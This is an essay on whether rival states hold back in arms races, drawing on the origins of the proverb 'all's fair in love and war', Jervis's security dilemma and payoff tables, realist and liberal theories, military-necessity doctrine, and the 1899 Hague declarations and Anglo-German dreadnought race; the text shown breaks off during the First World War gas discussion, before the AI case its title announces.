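# Do states keep to restraint in a technological race? Historical precedents and the case of AI

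## The saying, the security dilemma and how the claim can be tested

People quote the English proverb "All is fair in love and war" to excuse conduct they would condemn anywhere else, on the ground that lovers and soldiers have too much to lose to play by the rules. Applied to states, it means that governments drop restraint when their security is at stake, building the weapons they can build and using the ones they have. This claim can be tested against several past arms races, in which two or more rival states built up arms unusually fast in response to each other. During some of those races, the rivals also signed treaties to limit the weapons they were racing to build, and some of the treaties held. The United States and China now compete over artificial intelligence (AI), and whether rivals can hold back in this field is still an open question.

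### Where the saying comes from

The idea is older than the wording and at first applied only to love. Martin's *All's fair in love and war*, an entry on his website about the origins of phrases, traces it to Lyly's *Euphues*, a romance first published in December 1578: "Anye impietie may lawfully be committed in love, which is lawlesse."

War entered the saying with *Don Quixote*. Thomas Shelton's English version of 1620 says that love and war "are all one", and that because a soldier may lawfully use "sleights and stratagems to overcome the enemy", a suitor may use tricks as well. War is the uncontroversial half of that comparison, since hardly anyone, then or since, has objected to a general who deceives the enemy about where he will attack. The passage does not mention killing prisoners or burning towns.

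Later versions were broader. Martin quotes "All advantages are fair in Love and War" from William Taverner's comedy *The Artful Husband* (1717), and the modern form from the 1789 novel *The Relapse, or Myrtle Bank*, where the speaker is admitting to a lie. Popular accounts tend to date the saying later. CliffsNotes' *Who said "all's fair in love and war" and where?* dates the exact phrase to 1850, in a novel by Frank Smedley in which a character has opened somebody else's letter. Smedley's *Frank Fairlegh* first appeared as a book that year, but it had already run as a serial from 1846 to 1848, as Bywaters (2018) notes in *Novel 048*. If Martin has the 1789 line right, the phrase was about sixty years old by 1850. Both novels apply it to private wrongs far less serious than the bombing of cities.

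### Three things it could mean

People who argue about the proverb in politics often switch between three claims. The sweeping reading is that states at war always drop restraint. The survival reading is that they drop it when their survival seems to be at stake, and may keep it otherwise. This is close to the view of realists, who hold that states without a common government put power and survival before rules. The moral reading is that states that drop restraint are right to do so. History can bear directly on the first two readings, because both are about what states do. The third is a moral judgment, and someone can believe that frightened governments break rules and still think it wrong of them.

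President Eisenhower came close to the sweeping reading at a press conference in 1955, when he said of the resort to force that "there is just no limit, except … the limitations of force itself". The philosopher Teuber, in *Love and War, Unlimited*, contrasts this with a passage from the US Army's field manual. It forbids a commander to kill prisoners even if they slow his march, eat his supplies or seem certain to be freed when their own side advances. It also forbids killing them "on grounds of self-preservation". Teuber adds the court-martial of Lieutenant William Calley for the murders at My Lai in Vietnam in 1968. If everything were permitted in war, the killings at My Lai would not have been murder, and the army would have had no reason to try anyone for them.

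That is a good argument against the moral reading, at least as a report of what armies themselves accept. It is much weaker against the other two. A manual records what an army tells its soldiers to do, and they may not obey. Calley stood trial because he had broken the rules. The manual also deals with the self-preservation of a unit in the field, whereas the survival reading is about governments that fear for the whole country. A soldier's recollection, which Teuber takes from an oral history of the Six-Day War of 1967, is somewhat closer to evidence of conduct. Before the soldier's unit entered Nablus, the battalion commander ordered the men not to touch civilians and told them "Their blood be on your heads", and the men kept repeating the words to each other afterwards. So a rule can reach the soldiers who have to keep it, though one recollection can't show how often that happens.

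### What counts as restraint

Restraint in building means choosing not to develop or deploy a weapon or technology, or limiting how much of it a state has. Restraint in use means choosing not to use a weapon the state has, or using it only within rules. A state can show one without the other. For example, a state that stockpiles poison gas throughout a war but never releases it shows restraint in use but not in building.

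Suppose two enemies have both promised not to use gas. If one of them keeps the promise because the other does, and only for as long as the other does, that is reciprocity. If the other then releases gas, and the first answers with gas in order to punish the breach or force a return to the promise, that is a reprisal. From a distance a reprisal looks like plain lawlessness, yet it only makes sense if there is a rule to return to, so a bare count of violations will make rules look weaker than they are. (Governments know this too. A state that wanted to use gas all along has every reason to call it a reprisal.)

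Verification means checking that another party is keeping an agreement, for instance with inspectors or satellites. It tends to matter more for limits on building weapons than for limits on using them, because an army usually knows when it has been attacked with gas, while a stockpile can stay secret for years.

### Why states that want peace still arm

In *Idealist Internationalism and the Security Dilemma* (1950), the political scientist John Herz described the atomic stand-off of his day as the extreme form of a very old problem. Wherever groups live side by side with no higher authority over them, each has to worry that the others will attack or dominate it. So each gathers power, even if none of them wants conquest. This makes the others less secure, they prepare for the worst, and the first group ends up with more to fear than before. Herz named this mechanism the security dilemma and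 called the process a "vicious circle".

The historian Herbert Butterfield arrived at a very similar idea at about the same time, according to *'To Put Oneself into the other Fellow's Place'* (2008), an article on Herz. In *History and Human Relations* (1951), Butterfield saw no prospect that leaders and diplomats would ever overcome the suspicion. But if the dilemma is that hard to escape, Jervis (1978) asked in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, "why are we not all dead?" He answers that the dilemma is severe in some circumstances and mild in others, and he spends most of the article trying to identify which.

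A householder can put bars on the windows without threatening the neighbours, but states have few ways to protect themselves that don't also threaten others. Britain lived on imports and needed a fleet strong enough to keep the shipping lanes open, but such a fleet could also raid any coast and cut off anyone's trade. Leaders make the problem worse when they fail to see how their defences look to other states. In 1949 the US Secretary of State, Dean Acheson, assured the Senate that only an aggressor had reason to fear the NATO treaty, which implied that a Soviet protest would be proof of Soviet guilt. He referred any country that objected to the Biblical line about the guilty who flee when no one pursues them.

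States can also make the opposite mistake and underestimate an aggressor. Jervis writes that the British thought Hitler had limited and legitimate grievances, and that the resulting policy "helped destroy Europe". The security dilemma explains races between states that would both settle for what they have. When one of them is out for conquest, it is prudent for the other to arm.

### The choice in numbers

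In 1903 W. G. Nicholson wrote a memorandum for the British government on whether to build a railway to Seistan, near the border of Persia and Afghanistan. If only Britain built, it would gain a considerable defensive advantage. If only Russia built, Russia would gain an offensive one. If both built, the advantages would cancel out, and Britain would have spent a good deal of money for nothing. Nicholson concluded that, on balance, it was better to build. Jervis, who reprints the passage, points out that Nicholson never mentioned the possibility that neither would build.

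Including the missing case, the decision has four outcomes. The invented numbers below show what each outcome is worth to one state, and the same table applies to its rival.

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| State holds back | 4 | 0 |
| State races | 3 | 2 |

Let *p* be the chance that the rival holds back. Restraint is worth 4*p* on average, since it brings 4 if the rival holds back and nothing if the rival races. Racing is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + *p*. Restraint does at least as well when 4*p* ≥ 2 + *p*, which means *p* is at least 2/3.

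This is a trust dilemma, in which each side prefers restraint if it expects the other to hold back too. Game theorists also call it an assurance game or a stag hunt, after Rousseau's story of hunters who will all eat well if they trap a stag together, but will lose it if one of them runs after a rabbit. Both states like mutual restraint best, but they will race anyway if each puts the other's chance of holding back at 60 percent.

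If the payoff for racing alone rises from 3 to 5, racing is worth 5*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + 3*p*, which is always more than the 4*p* that restraint is worth. The game is then a prisoner's dilemma, in which racing is better for each side whatever the other does, though both would prefer mutual restraint (4 each) to the race they get (2 each). Trust doesn't help, because even if the rival is certain to hold back, racing brings 5 and restraint 4. Jervis notes that in a single round the only rational move is to defect. If the rivals expect to go on dealing with each other indefinitely, cooperation becomes possible again. If a mutual race becomes the worst outcome for both, the game turns into Chicken, where each side tries to convince the other that it will stand firm, so that the other has to back down.

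For the proverb, though, the most important entry is the 0, the payoff for holding back while the rival races. Jervis thought fear of this outcome drives the security dilemma more strongly than anything else. If the state that holds back alone ceases to exist, and we score that as −98 in the first table, restraint is worth 4*p* − 98(1 − *p*) and matches racing only when *p* reaches 100/101, or about 99 percent. The state likes peace as much as it did before, but wrongly trusting its rival would now destroy it. Jervis makes the same point with a hunter who will starve if he does not eat today, and who therefore goes after the rabbit even if he prefers venison and trusts his friends.

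Conversely, a state needs less trust when falling behind would hurt it less. If a state that falls behind keeps a payoff of 1, the trust it needs drops from 2/3 to 1/2. States that can survive being cheated have time to wait and see what the other side does. Jervis adds that rivals can partly create this safety themselves by dividing one large bargain into a series of small ones, so that no single betrayal does much harm.

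### Attack, defence and four worlds

Military technology strongly affects these payoffs, and Jervis identified two variables. One is whether attack or defence has the advantage. Attack has the advantage when it is easier to destroy the other side's army and take its land than to protect one's own.

Whether attack or defence has the advantage affects how much states spend in an arms race. Suppose 50 spent on defence offsets 100 that a rival has spent on attack. The rival, if it still feels threatened, answers the 50 with 25, and so on. Each step is half the last, so total spending stays below 200. If each side has to match the other in full, the race has no natural end. In a crisis, when attack has the advantage, whoever strikes first does better, so even a peaceful government has a reason not to wait.

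The other variable is whether states can tell offensive weapons from defensive ones. In the 1970s land-based missiles could destroy cities in retaliation or hit the enemy's missiles in a first strike, so each side had to treat the other's missiles as a threat to its own. Submarine-based missiles were probably too inaccurate to hit many military targets, and they were of little use for hunting the other side's submarines, so one side could build more of them without making the other side's missiles less safe. Jervis conceded that this would not hold if leaders believed that large numbers of missiles impress people, or that a nuclear war can be kept limited.

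The two variables give four worlds.

| | Attack has the advantage | Defence has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Attack and defence look alike | Doubly dangerous: peaceful states have to behave like aggressors, and arms races are likely | The security dilemma operates, but rivals can both be fairly safe; the closest match to most of history |
| Attack and defence look different | No security dilemma, but aggression is possible; what a state buys gives warning of its aims | Doubly stable: peaceful states have no reason to buy offensive arms |

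Jervis gives Europe before 1914 as the closest example of the doubly dangerous world, though he admits that no case fits completely and that the theory does not easily explain how the powers had got through several earlier crises without a war. He also writes that the doubly stable world would have existed in the same decade if leaders had understood their own technology, since trenches and machine guns gave the defence an overwhelming advantage. The two worlds differ only in what leaders believed about the same weapons. This makes it hard to judge the danger of a race from the weapons alone, because the people who had to decide often misjudged the balance between attack and defence and found out only by fighting.

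### What each reading predicts

On the sweeping reading, states at war hold nothing back. This reading is false if even one government at war clearly had a weapon, expected to gain by using it, and chose not to. The expected gain is essential, since an army that leaves its gas unused because the wind is blowing the wrong way has not shown restraint.

The survival reading is harder to test. If it is right, restraint should fade as fear grows. States should keep the rules in small wars far from home and break them when the capital is in danger. They should accept limits on weapons they could safely fall behind in, and refuse the limits or cheat where falling behind might be fatal. It would count against the reading if a state kept a rule even though it believed it faced destruction and could have gained by breaking the rule. But if historians infer the fear from the breach, every breach confirms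 the reading and nothing can count against it. They need separate evidence of the fear, such as cabinet minutes, intelligence estimates, or memoranda like Nicholson's from before the decision.

Restraint based on fear of retaliation, such as not using poison gas because the enemy would respond in kind, is a counterexample to the sweeping reading. But realists can fairly claim it as support for their view, because the state is protecting its own survival. Looking at how states treat enemies who cannot retaliate helps show whether a rule has any force of its own.

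Restraint in building allows a sharper test, because the two games predict different behavior. Rivals in a trust dilemma should agree on limits more often when they trust each other more or would lose less by being cheated. Verification, a comfortable lead, or weapons that protect without threatening could bring this about. In a one-off prisoner's dilemma, rivals should race however much they trust each other, unless the payoffs change.

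The moral reading is not a prediction about conduct, and counting kept and broken promises could not establish it. But it does depend on facts. Governments usually defend a breach by claiming military necessity, meaning that they had to do it to win, and the law accepts that defence only within limits. The defence fails if the rival was never in the race or if the breach brought no advantage, and historians can sometimes determine whether either was the case.

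## The argument that war leaves rules powerless, from Thucydides to modern realism

In *The Tragedy of Great Power Politics* (2001), the political scientist John Mearsheimer, one of the best-known realists, set out a theory that supports the survival reading of the proverb. He lists its five assumptions in a later interview, *Conversations in International Relations* (2006): no authority stands above states; all great powers have some ability to attack; no state can ever be certain what another intends; states seek to survive; and great powers are rational, in the sense that they calculate what will serve them.

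Mearsheimer uses these assumptions to explain why states pursue power, but they also support an argument that rules will not restrain them. Suppose two rivals have promised to limit some weapon. No court or police force can make either of them keep the promise. Each could attack the other, and neither can be sure of the other's intentions, which may also change. A government that puts survival first and thinks ahead will not rely on such a promise for its safety, so it will cheat, build the weapon openly, or refuse to sign in the first place.

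This argument also depends on the premise that keeping the rule makes the state less secure. That premise isn't among the five assumptions, and it is often false. Neither side loses security by keeping a ban on a weapon that neither wants, so a realist can expect both to keep it. The argument supports a narrower conclusion, that a rule has no force of its own once it conflicts with security. How many cases this covers depends on how often rules and security conflict, and on whether "security" means the country's survival or any advantage over a rival.

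Slenzok (2025), in *What is Wrong with Mearsheimer's Offensive Realism?*, argues that three of Mearsheimer's assumptions (uncertain intentions, the primacy of survival and the rationality of leaders) are either untenable or too weak to support his conclusions, depending on how one interprets them. Survival is probably the clearest example. The claim that states never put anything above survival is false, since some have chosen to fight when they could have survived by surrendering. The weaker claim that states generally want to survive is true, but it does not follow that they will break any rule that poses a small risk to their survival.

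### The older sources in context

Realists usually trace their view to Thucydides' history of the war between Athens and Sparta. In 416 BC Athens sent 38 ships and more than 3,000 soldiers against Melos, a small island that had tried to stay neutral. The Athenian generals told the Melian magistrates that they would not discuss justice, only what was feasible. They said that "they that have odds of power exact as much as they can", in Thomas Hobbes's translation, which the philosopher Michael Walzer quotes in *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977). The magistrates refused to submit, hoping for help from Sparta that never arrived. The city fell after a siege of some months. The Athenians killed the men of military age, enslaved the women and children, and settled 500 colonists on the island.

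Thucydides composed the speeches himself, and much of the debate is about security. The generals feared that their subjects would see a neutral Melos as a sign of Athenian weakness and revolt. The Melians answered that attacking one neutral would turn all the others into enemies. Thucydides does not settle which side was right. The generals were defending an empire rather than Athens's survival, though they would have said that a city that stops ruling others soon has to obey them.

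The Latin saying "When arms speak, the laws are silent" comes from *Pro Milone*, Cicero's defence of Milo, who was on trial for killing a political enemy, Clodius, in a fight on the Appian Way in 52 BC. Cicero told the jury that anyone who waits for the law while a robber attacks him will suffer before the law can help. He added that the law itself authorises self-defence. On this account, the laws are silent in the sense that they permit self-defence, and a jury decides afterwards whether the facts fit that permission.

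The maxim does have a wartime version. Plutarch's *Regum et imperatorum apophthegmata*, a collection of sayings, tells how the general Marius illegally made a thousand brave soldiers Roman citizens and told his critics that he couldn't hear the laws for the clash of arms. But the law he broke concerned citizenship, and breaking it was an act of generosity. In 1941, in a case about detention without trial, the English judge Lord Atkin reversed the maxim: "amid the clash of arms, the laws are not silent." ICLR's *Silent enim leges inter arma*, an entry in a legal glossary, cites his remark as evidence that the maxim is far from true today. However, Atkin was dissenting, and the other judges let the detention stand.

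Hobbes stated the premise about authority bluntly in *Leviathan* (1651): "Where there is no common power, there is no law," and without law nothing is unjust. He defined war as a known readiness to fight, even when no fighting is under way. By that definition, kings are always at war, since they face each other like gladiators, with forts, garrisons and spies. But he added that kings protect their subjects' industry by doing this, so it does not bring the misery of life without any government.

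Hobbes also left more room for agreement than his reputation suggests. He held that everyone ought to seek peace as far as there is hope of getting it, and to be willing, "when others are so too", to give up the right to do anything he likes. A man who gives it up alone would only "expose himself to prey". This is reciprocity, and Jervis put the fear behind it, of holding back while a rival does not, at the centre of the security dilemma.

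The Prussian general Carl von Clausewitz comes nearest to the sweeping reading. On the first page of his argument in *On War*, an unfinished treatise, he dismisses the usages of international law as restrictions "almost imperceptible and hardly worth mentioning". He reasons that whoever uses force unsparingly will beat an opponent who uses less, so the opponent has to match him. Each side also risks being overthrown until it has overthrown the other. If each then raises its effort to exceed the other's, he argues, nothing stops the escalation short of the extreme.

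A few pages later, though, Clausewitz dismisses such a conclusion as a "paper law". Military Strategy Magazine's *The Continuing Relevance of Clausewitz* notes that he thought such pure war a "logical fantasy". Real enemies already know something about each other, they cannot use all their forces in one blow, and the loser can often hope to recover later. Governments therefore fit their effort to what they want from the war, and wars range from extermination down to armed observation. Clausewitz does not credit the law for this restraint. He thinks civilised nations spare prisoners and towns because they have learned more effective ways of using force. Like the survival reading, his account still allows for a great deal of restraint when the stakes are low.

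### How much power is enough?

Realists disagree about whether a state can make itself safer by holding back. Kenneth Waltz, whose *Theory of International Politics* (1979) revived the school, started from only two of the five assumptions: that no authority stands above states, and that states seek to survive. As Mearsheimer explains, Waltz thought that when one great power gets too greedy, the others join together and crush it, so a sensible state wants only an "appropriate" amount of power. Some of Waltz's followers went further and argued that war hardly ever pays. This school of thought is called defensive realism. Mearsheimer's own theory, offensive realism, holds that a great power acts rationally when it tries to dominate its region. *The Best Defense*, a review of Mearsheimer's book in The National Interest, says that states in the defensive account stop seeking power when they feel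 reasonably secure, while states in the offensive account want as much as they can get.

A defensive realist can expect a government to accept a limit on its fleet because a larger fleet would frighten its neighbours into an alliance. An offensive realist would expect the same government to pass up the larger fleet only if it could not afford it or expected the attempt to fail.

Mearsheimer points to Imperial Germany, Imperial Japan and Nazi Germany, all of which tried to dominate their regions when Waltz's theory implies that they should not have. Waltz replied that his theory explains outcomes, not the conduct of particular states, and that explaining foolish conduct requires a separate theory of foreign policy. Mearsheimer calls this an "escape hatch" and sets a clear standard for his own theory, which is that any strategically foolish act by a great power counts against it. But coalitions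 defeated all three states, much as Waltz would have expected. The cases seem to support Mearsheimer on what great powers attempt and Waltz on what happens to them afterwards. For the cases to fully support his theory, Mearsheimer has to show that these bids for dominance were reasonable gambles at the time.

### Military necessity inside the law and above it

Governments that break a rule usually say that they had to, and seldom cite a theory of international politics. Lawyers have argued since the nineteenth century over how much that defense excuses, and the American Civil War produced an influential answer.

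Union commanders disagreed about how harshly to fight. Emerging Civil War's *War Is Hell, But Even Hell Has Rules* (2026) contrasts their theories and mentions that General John Pope defended severe measures as military necessity. In April 1863 President Lincoln issued the legal scholar Francis Lieber's *Instructions for the Government of Armies of the United States*, which became known as the Lieber Code. Article 5 seems to support the argument that war leaves rules powerless: "To save the country is paramount to all other considerations." But Article 14 limits military necessity to measures that are both "indispensable for securing the ends of the war" and lawful under the modern law and usages of war.

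Because both conditions apply, necessity cannot make an unlawful act lawful. It narrows what soldiers may do, since even a lawful act of destruction has to serve the war. Lieber listed acts that necessity never permits, including torture to extract confessions and the use of poison.

The Lieber Code of 1863 was nevertheless very permissive. Article 15 allowed the deaths of unarmed people where these were "incidentally unavoidable". Article 17, as the Library of Congress' *The Lieber Code* (2018) points out, allowed an army to starve unarmed enemies as well as armed ones to end the war sooner. Article 60 let a commander "in great straits" refuse to take prisoners if they would endanger his own force. The later field manual that Teuber quotes forbids killing prisoners even for self-preservation. So at some point the US Army gave up, at least on paper, an exception for exactly the situation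 where, according to the survival reading, rules fail.

German writers took the opposite course with their doctrine of *Kriegsraison* ("reason of war"), which held that the necessities of war come before the rules of war. The doctrine keeps Lieber's first condition and drops the second, so it permits any breach that success requires. According to *Hundred Years Between the Poles* (2014), an essay from the Berlin think tank GPPi, Germany's military leaders and lawyers commonly believed that necessity governed the entire law of war, and that combat itself supplied the law where no express rule existed. Other European governments disagreed when they met to codify the rules in 1899, and judges rejected the doctrine in the trials after the Second World War.

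A rule against killing prisoners matters only when a commander has a reason to kill them. *Kriegsraison* releases him from the rule in that case and lets his own army judge whether the reason is good enough. Under Lieber's approach, the people who wrote the rule had already weighed military needs against it, and the officer in the field is not allowed to weigh them again. A realist can object that he will do so anyway, and may be right, but under Lieber's rule a court can try him for it.

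The dispute has not entirely gone away. Horton, in *Kriegsraison or Military Necessity?*, accuses the Bush administration of trying to revive the German doctrine under the American name in the conflicts after 2001. Lawyers who accept that the law binds still disagree, though more mildly. Luban (2013), in *Military Necessity and the Cultures of Military Law*, finds that military lawyers start from necessity and assume that the law must accommodate it, while humanitarian lawyers start from human dignity, so the two groups systematically read the same rules differently.

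### What hypocrisy shows

Walzer quotes the proverb on the first page of *Just and Unjust Wars* and argues against it throughout the opening chapter. He thinks the generals at Melos confused two meanings of "necessary", inevitable and indispensable. Whoever proposed in Athens to kill the Melians could only have meant that it was indispensable to the empire. That was a guess about risks, which the citizens were free to doubt, as they had before. After the allied city of Mytilene rebelled in 428 BC, the assembly voted to kill all its men, then reversed the decision the next day. Diodotus, the speaker who won the second debate, appealed to Athens' interests. But as Walzer notes, the citizens held that debate only because they were ashamed of their first decision.

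Walzer's best-known argument is that "wherever we find hypocrisy, we also find moral knowledge." Leaders claim to spare civilians, even when they do not, because other people will judge them and act on that judgment. If everyone thought like the generals at Melos, nobody would bother to pretend. Hypocrites are also limited in what they can claim. A government that says it is fighting in self-defence has to point to an attack or a threat of one, and others can check whether there was one.

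I think Walzer is right that this refutes the idea that moral language in war is empty.

 

Lying about violations is weaker evidence that rules change conduct. A general who shells a town and lies about it has still broken the rule, so a collection of such lies leaves out the cases in which the rule worked. Better evidence would be a case in which a government wanted an option, discussed it in private, and dropped it because it could not have defended it in public, though such decisions leave fewer traces than massacres do.

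Still, enough embarrassment can change a state's decision. In the prisoner's dilemma described earlier, racing alone brought 5 and mutual restraint 4. Suppose that allies and voters punish whichever state breaks the rule first, and that this lowers its payoff by 2. Racing alone now brings 3, which turns the game into a trust dilemma, and restraint becomes the better choice if the chance that the rival will hold back is at least 2/3. So a norm whose only penalty is embarrassment can make cooperation possible where it was not. But if holding back alone would mean destruction, scored at −98 as before, then even with this penalty the state would need to be about 99 percent confident that its rival will hold back. Hypocrisy therefore counts against the sweeping reading but does little to weaken the survival reading.

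### Supreme emergency

Walzer himself allows leaders to override the rights of innocent people when an imminent danger is so unusual and horrible that it threatens the existence of their political community. He calls such a situation a supreme emergency, and his main example is the British bombing of German cities early in the Second World War. He makes this exception "not without hesitation and worry".

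Hendrickson argues in *In Defense of Realism* that the book therefore "begins by rejecting realism and ends by accepting it". He denies that serious realists ever placed war beyond morality. When they plead necessity, he argues, they are making a moral choice that the survival of the state outweighs its other duties. By limiting this plea to extreme situations, they accept that the rules bind in ordinary ones. He cites Thomas Jefferson, who put saving the country when it was in danger above obeying written law. The eighteenth-century jurist Emer de Vattel held instead that self-preservation does not justify means that are unjust in themselves.

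Hendrickson and Walzer still disagree about cases short of an emergency. Hendrickson writes that most realists would accept breaking the rules if it shortened the war and greatly reduced the total suffering. Walzer would not. Hendrickson also concedes that the doctrine is inherently open to abuse, because states easily confuse being less secure with being about to perish. Smith, who defends Walzer against Hendrickson, thinks the main point is this need to limit appeals to necessity.

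Bellamy, in *Supreme emergencies and the protection of non combatants in war*, argues that the exception is unnecessary because the ordinary rule of proportionality already lets leaders take greater risks with the lives of enemy civilians in an emergency, provided that they aim at military targets and the deaths are a foreseen side effect. This would rule out bombing a city to kill its inhabitants, however desperate the war. It also has a practical advantage, since outsiders can examine what an air force aimed at more easily than how frightened a cabinet was.

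Waldron's *Reflections on "Supreme Emergency"* raises the question of whether the enemy could use the exception too. A government that is losing a war of conquest it started will also believe that its existence is at stake. If any community in danger may use the exception, the aggressor may too. If only the side with a just cause may use it, both sides will claim a just cause.

None of this bears directly on how governments behave. But Walzer allows an exception in the same situation where the survival reading predicts that states will break the rules, so his book gives no reason to expect restraint from a state that believes it faces destruction.

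### Rules among states that will meet again

Liberal institutionalists, such as the political scientist Robert Keohane, make a different argument from Walzer's. They accept that states are self-interested and have no authority above them. But they argue that rules can still serve such states, because the states expect to keep dealing with each other.

The repeated prisoner's dilemma shows how this works. Let *d* be the chance, after each round, that there will be another. Two states that both hold back earn 4 in every round, which adds up to 4/(1 − *d*) on average. If one breaks the rule, it earns 5 in that round, but the other then races in every later round and both earn 2. The state that broke the rule therefore earns 5 + 2*d*/(1 − *d*) on average. Restraint does at least as well when 4 ≥ 5 − 3*d*, or when *d* is at least 1/3. A state can therefore have reason to hold back without being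 kind or fearing a court, as long as it thinks the relationship is reasonably likely to continue.

Now suppose the victim takes one extra round to discover the breach. The cheat earns 5 twice before the punishment starts, so restraint is the better choice only if the chance of another round is at least 58 percent. This is why institutionalists care so much about inspections and shared information. Even an inspectorate that cannot punish anybody makes cheating less attractive if it shortens the time before the other side finds out. Snyder (2002), in *Mearsheimer's World*, praises Mearsheimer's book as a major theoretical advance but complains that it gives "short shrift" to institutions and domestic politics.

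Medieval soldiers had a financial interest in the rule against killing prisoners, whom they could ransom. At Agincourt in 1415, Henry V abandoned the rule and ordered his men to kill their captives because he feared that the French were about to renew the battle. According to French chroniclers whom Walzer cites, many of the English knights refused, mainly because they did not want to lose the ransoms, but also because they thought the killing dishonourable.

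Realists have two good answers to the institutionalists. The first is that a state may care only about being ahead of its rival. Mutual restraint (4 each) is then worth no more to it than a mutual race (2 each), since both leave the two states level. It loses nothing if restraint gives way to a race, so the prospect of future rounds gives it no reason to hold back. Offensive realism tends to see states this way, but a state that wants only enough power to be safe, as Waltz recommended, still gains from the agreement.

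The other answer is that the calculation above assumes the victim survives to retaliate. If one breach could settle the rivalry for good, so that the winner keeps getting 5 and the loser cannot respond, restraint is never the better choice, however long the future. A government that expects to be overthrown next month also has little reason for restraint, because it has few future dealings to lose, though its leaders may still hold back if they expect to stand trial.

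## The Hague promises, the dreadnought race and the First World War, 1899 to 1918

The governments that fought the First World War had promised each other in 1899 not to use certain weapons. Their officials recorded why they broke those promises, and in one case calculated the expected gain in tons of shipping. Historians can therefore compare what these governments promised with what they did, and with how frightened their officials were.

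### What the powers promised at The Hague

In 1898 the Russian foreign minister, Count Muraviev, invited the other powers to a peace conference in the name of Tsar Nicholas II. Many people expected disarmament, but as Hawkins (1986) explains in *Captain Mahan, Admiral Fisher and Arms Control at the Hague, 1899*, the Russians wanted only to "put an end to the constantly increasing development of armaments" and leave the balance of power unchanged. Russia was poorer than its rivals and feared the cost of keeping up.

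Delegates from 26 governments met at The Hague in May 1899. They failed to agree on any cut in armies, navies or military budgets, according to American Foreign Relations' *Arbitration Mediation and Conciliation*, but they agreed to some limits on the use of weapons. One declaration banned dropping explosives from balloons for five years. Another banned bullets that expand or flatten easily in the human body. The third, *Declaration (IV,2) concerning Asphyxiating Gases*, banned the use of "projectiles the sole object of which is the diffusion of asphyxiating ...". A separate convention on land warfare forbade "poison or poisoned arms".

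Captain Alfred Mahan, the American naval delegate, opposed the gas ban. He argued that nobody had yet built an effective gas shell, and that it made little sense to protect soldiers from choking on gas while navies remained free to sink a ship at night and drown hundreds of sailors (The Trench, *Before the 1925 Geneva Protocol*).

The declarations on gas and bullets bound a party only in a war against other parties, and they stopped binding everyone in that war as soon as a state outside the agreement joined either side. The terms were reciprocal because no government wanted to hold back against an enemy that had promised nothing. These terms also left colonial peoples unprotected, because they could not become parties.

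The Dutch government's list of parties, Treaty Database's *Declaration concerning the prohibition of the use of projectiles*, shows that the gas declaration took effect for Germany, France, Russia, Belgium and Austria-Hungary in September 1900. Japan followed a month later and Britain in 1907, but the United States never joined. When Germany first released chlorine in April 1915, every great power in the war was a party, so Germany could not invoke the exit clause. American entry in April 1917 would have released them all from the declaration, but by then both sides had been using gas for well over a year.

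The other two declarations banned expanding bullets and bombing from balloons. The balloon ban had expired by 1914, and Germany, France and Russia had not joined the version that other states renewed in 1907. The warring armies accused each other of firing expanding bullets but kept issuing hard-jacketed ones. Expanding bullets would not have helped an army get past barbed wire and machine guns, so states gave up very little by keeping the rule, and a realist would expect them to keep it.

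### The dreadnought race

While the diplomats were discussing limits, Germany was starting to build a battle fleet. Its navy laws of 1898 and 1900 set out a programme aimed at Britain, under which Germany would have two capital ships (the largest warships) for every three British ones. Admiral Alfred von Tirpitz wanted a fleet with a real chance in a defensive war in the North Sea, and he also expected it to pressure Britain into accepting Germany as an equal world power, according to *The Making of a Naval Race*, an article in the encyclopedia 1914-1918-online. Britain depended on imported food and had a small army, so its government was bound to notice the pressure more than the defensive purpose.

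Until well after 1906, British planners worried more about France and Russia than about Germany. In 1906 the Royal Navy commissioned HMS *Dreadnought*, which had ten 12-inch guns where earlier battleships typically had four, and turbine engines that could sustain almost 21 knots. Abbatiello (2016), in *Dreadnought, HMS*, writes that the ship made all other battleships obsolete. Most of those were British, so critics accused the First Sea Lord, Sir John Fisher, of throwing away Britain's lead. Germany could now start again from nearly the same position as Britain.

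Fisher reasonably answered that the American, Italian and Japanese navies were already planning ships of the same type, so Britain could not have kept its old advantage by declining to build one and could only choose whether to be first. Like Nicholson with the Seistan railway, Fisher left out the possibility that nobody would build. It is hard to blame him, because the conference of 1899 had just shown how little interest the powers had in limiting their navies.

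Britain and Germany were each reacting partly to a threat they had overestimated. Germany increased its building rate to three large ships a year in its navy bill of 1906 and to four a year in 1908. In 1909 the British suspected that German yards were secretly building faster than the published programme, and ministers warned Parliament that Germany might have seventeen dreadnoughts by the spring of 1912. Britain ordered eight of its own in a single year, but by the spring of 1912 Germany had only nine. German leaders, meanwhile, feared a sudden British attack on their fleet.

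Between 1905 and 1914, naval spending rose from roughly £33 million to more than £50 million in Britain, and from about £11 million to about £22 million in Germany. The two governments tried several times to negotiate. In February 1912 Richard Haldane, the British war minister, went to Berlin, where the Germans asked for a promise of British neutrality in a European war in return for slowing their programme. Britain would promise only not to join an unprovoked attack on Germany. Tirpitz, who could effectively veto a deal, did not want one anyway. While Haldane was in Berlin, Winston Churchill, who ran the British navy, said in a speech that the fleet was a necessity for Britain but something of a luxury for Germany. The remark caused great offence in Germany.

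A month later Churchill proposed a building "holiday". If Germany dropped the three capital ships it planned for 1913, Britain would drop the five it would otherwise build in reply. Both governments would have saved money, but they were competing over the ratio of German to British ships, and the offer would have kept it at about three to five, below the two to three that Tirpitz wanted. Britain could therefore make the offer without risking its lead. 1914-1918-online dismisses all the talk of holidays as propaganda.

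Britain entered the war with 29 dreadnoughts and battlecruisers (faster ships with thinner armour) to Germany's 17. Counting ships under construction, Britain had 45 to Germany's 26, which left Germany only four ships short of Tirpitz's ratio. The programme still failed, because the ratio had not made Britain concede anything. The Liberal government had raised taxes to stay ahead, which caused a constitutional crisis, and had left little doubt that it would raise them again.

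The German government found it much harder to raise new taxes, and critics inside and outside it wanted the money spent on the army, which had to face France and Russia. The German building rate had fallen by 1912, and the race slackened without a treaty. The reason was probably the difference Churchill had tactlessly pointed out. Germany could fall behind at sea and still defend itself on land, whereas Britain might have starved if it fell behind. Jervis's argument would likewise suggest that the state in less danger from losing the race would be the one to stop.

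Historians disagree about how much the naval race mattered. Many specialists on the Royal Navy now think Germany was only one of several concerns behind British policy. 1914-1918-online concludes that the race did not cause the decision for war in 1914, but left both countries suspicious and added to the German elite's panic that Germany would lose its place as a world power.

### Gas and the wording of a promise

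The gas declaration had three gaps. It did not clearly cover irritants such as tear gas, it might not cover shells that scattered shrapnel as well as gas (since spreading gas was not their "sole object"), and it did not cover gas released without a projectile. By April 1915 the warring armies had tried weapons of all three kinds.

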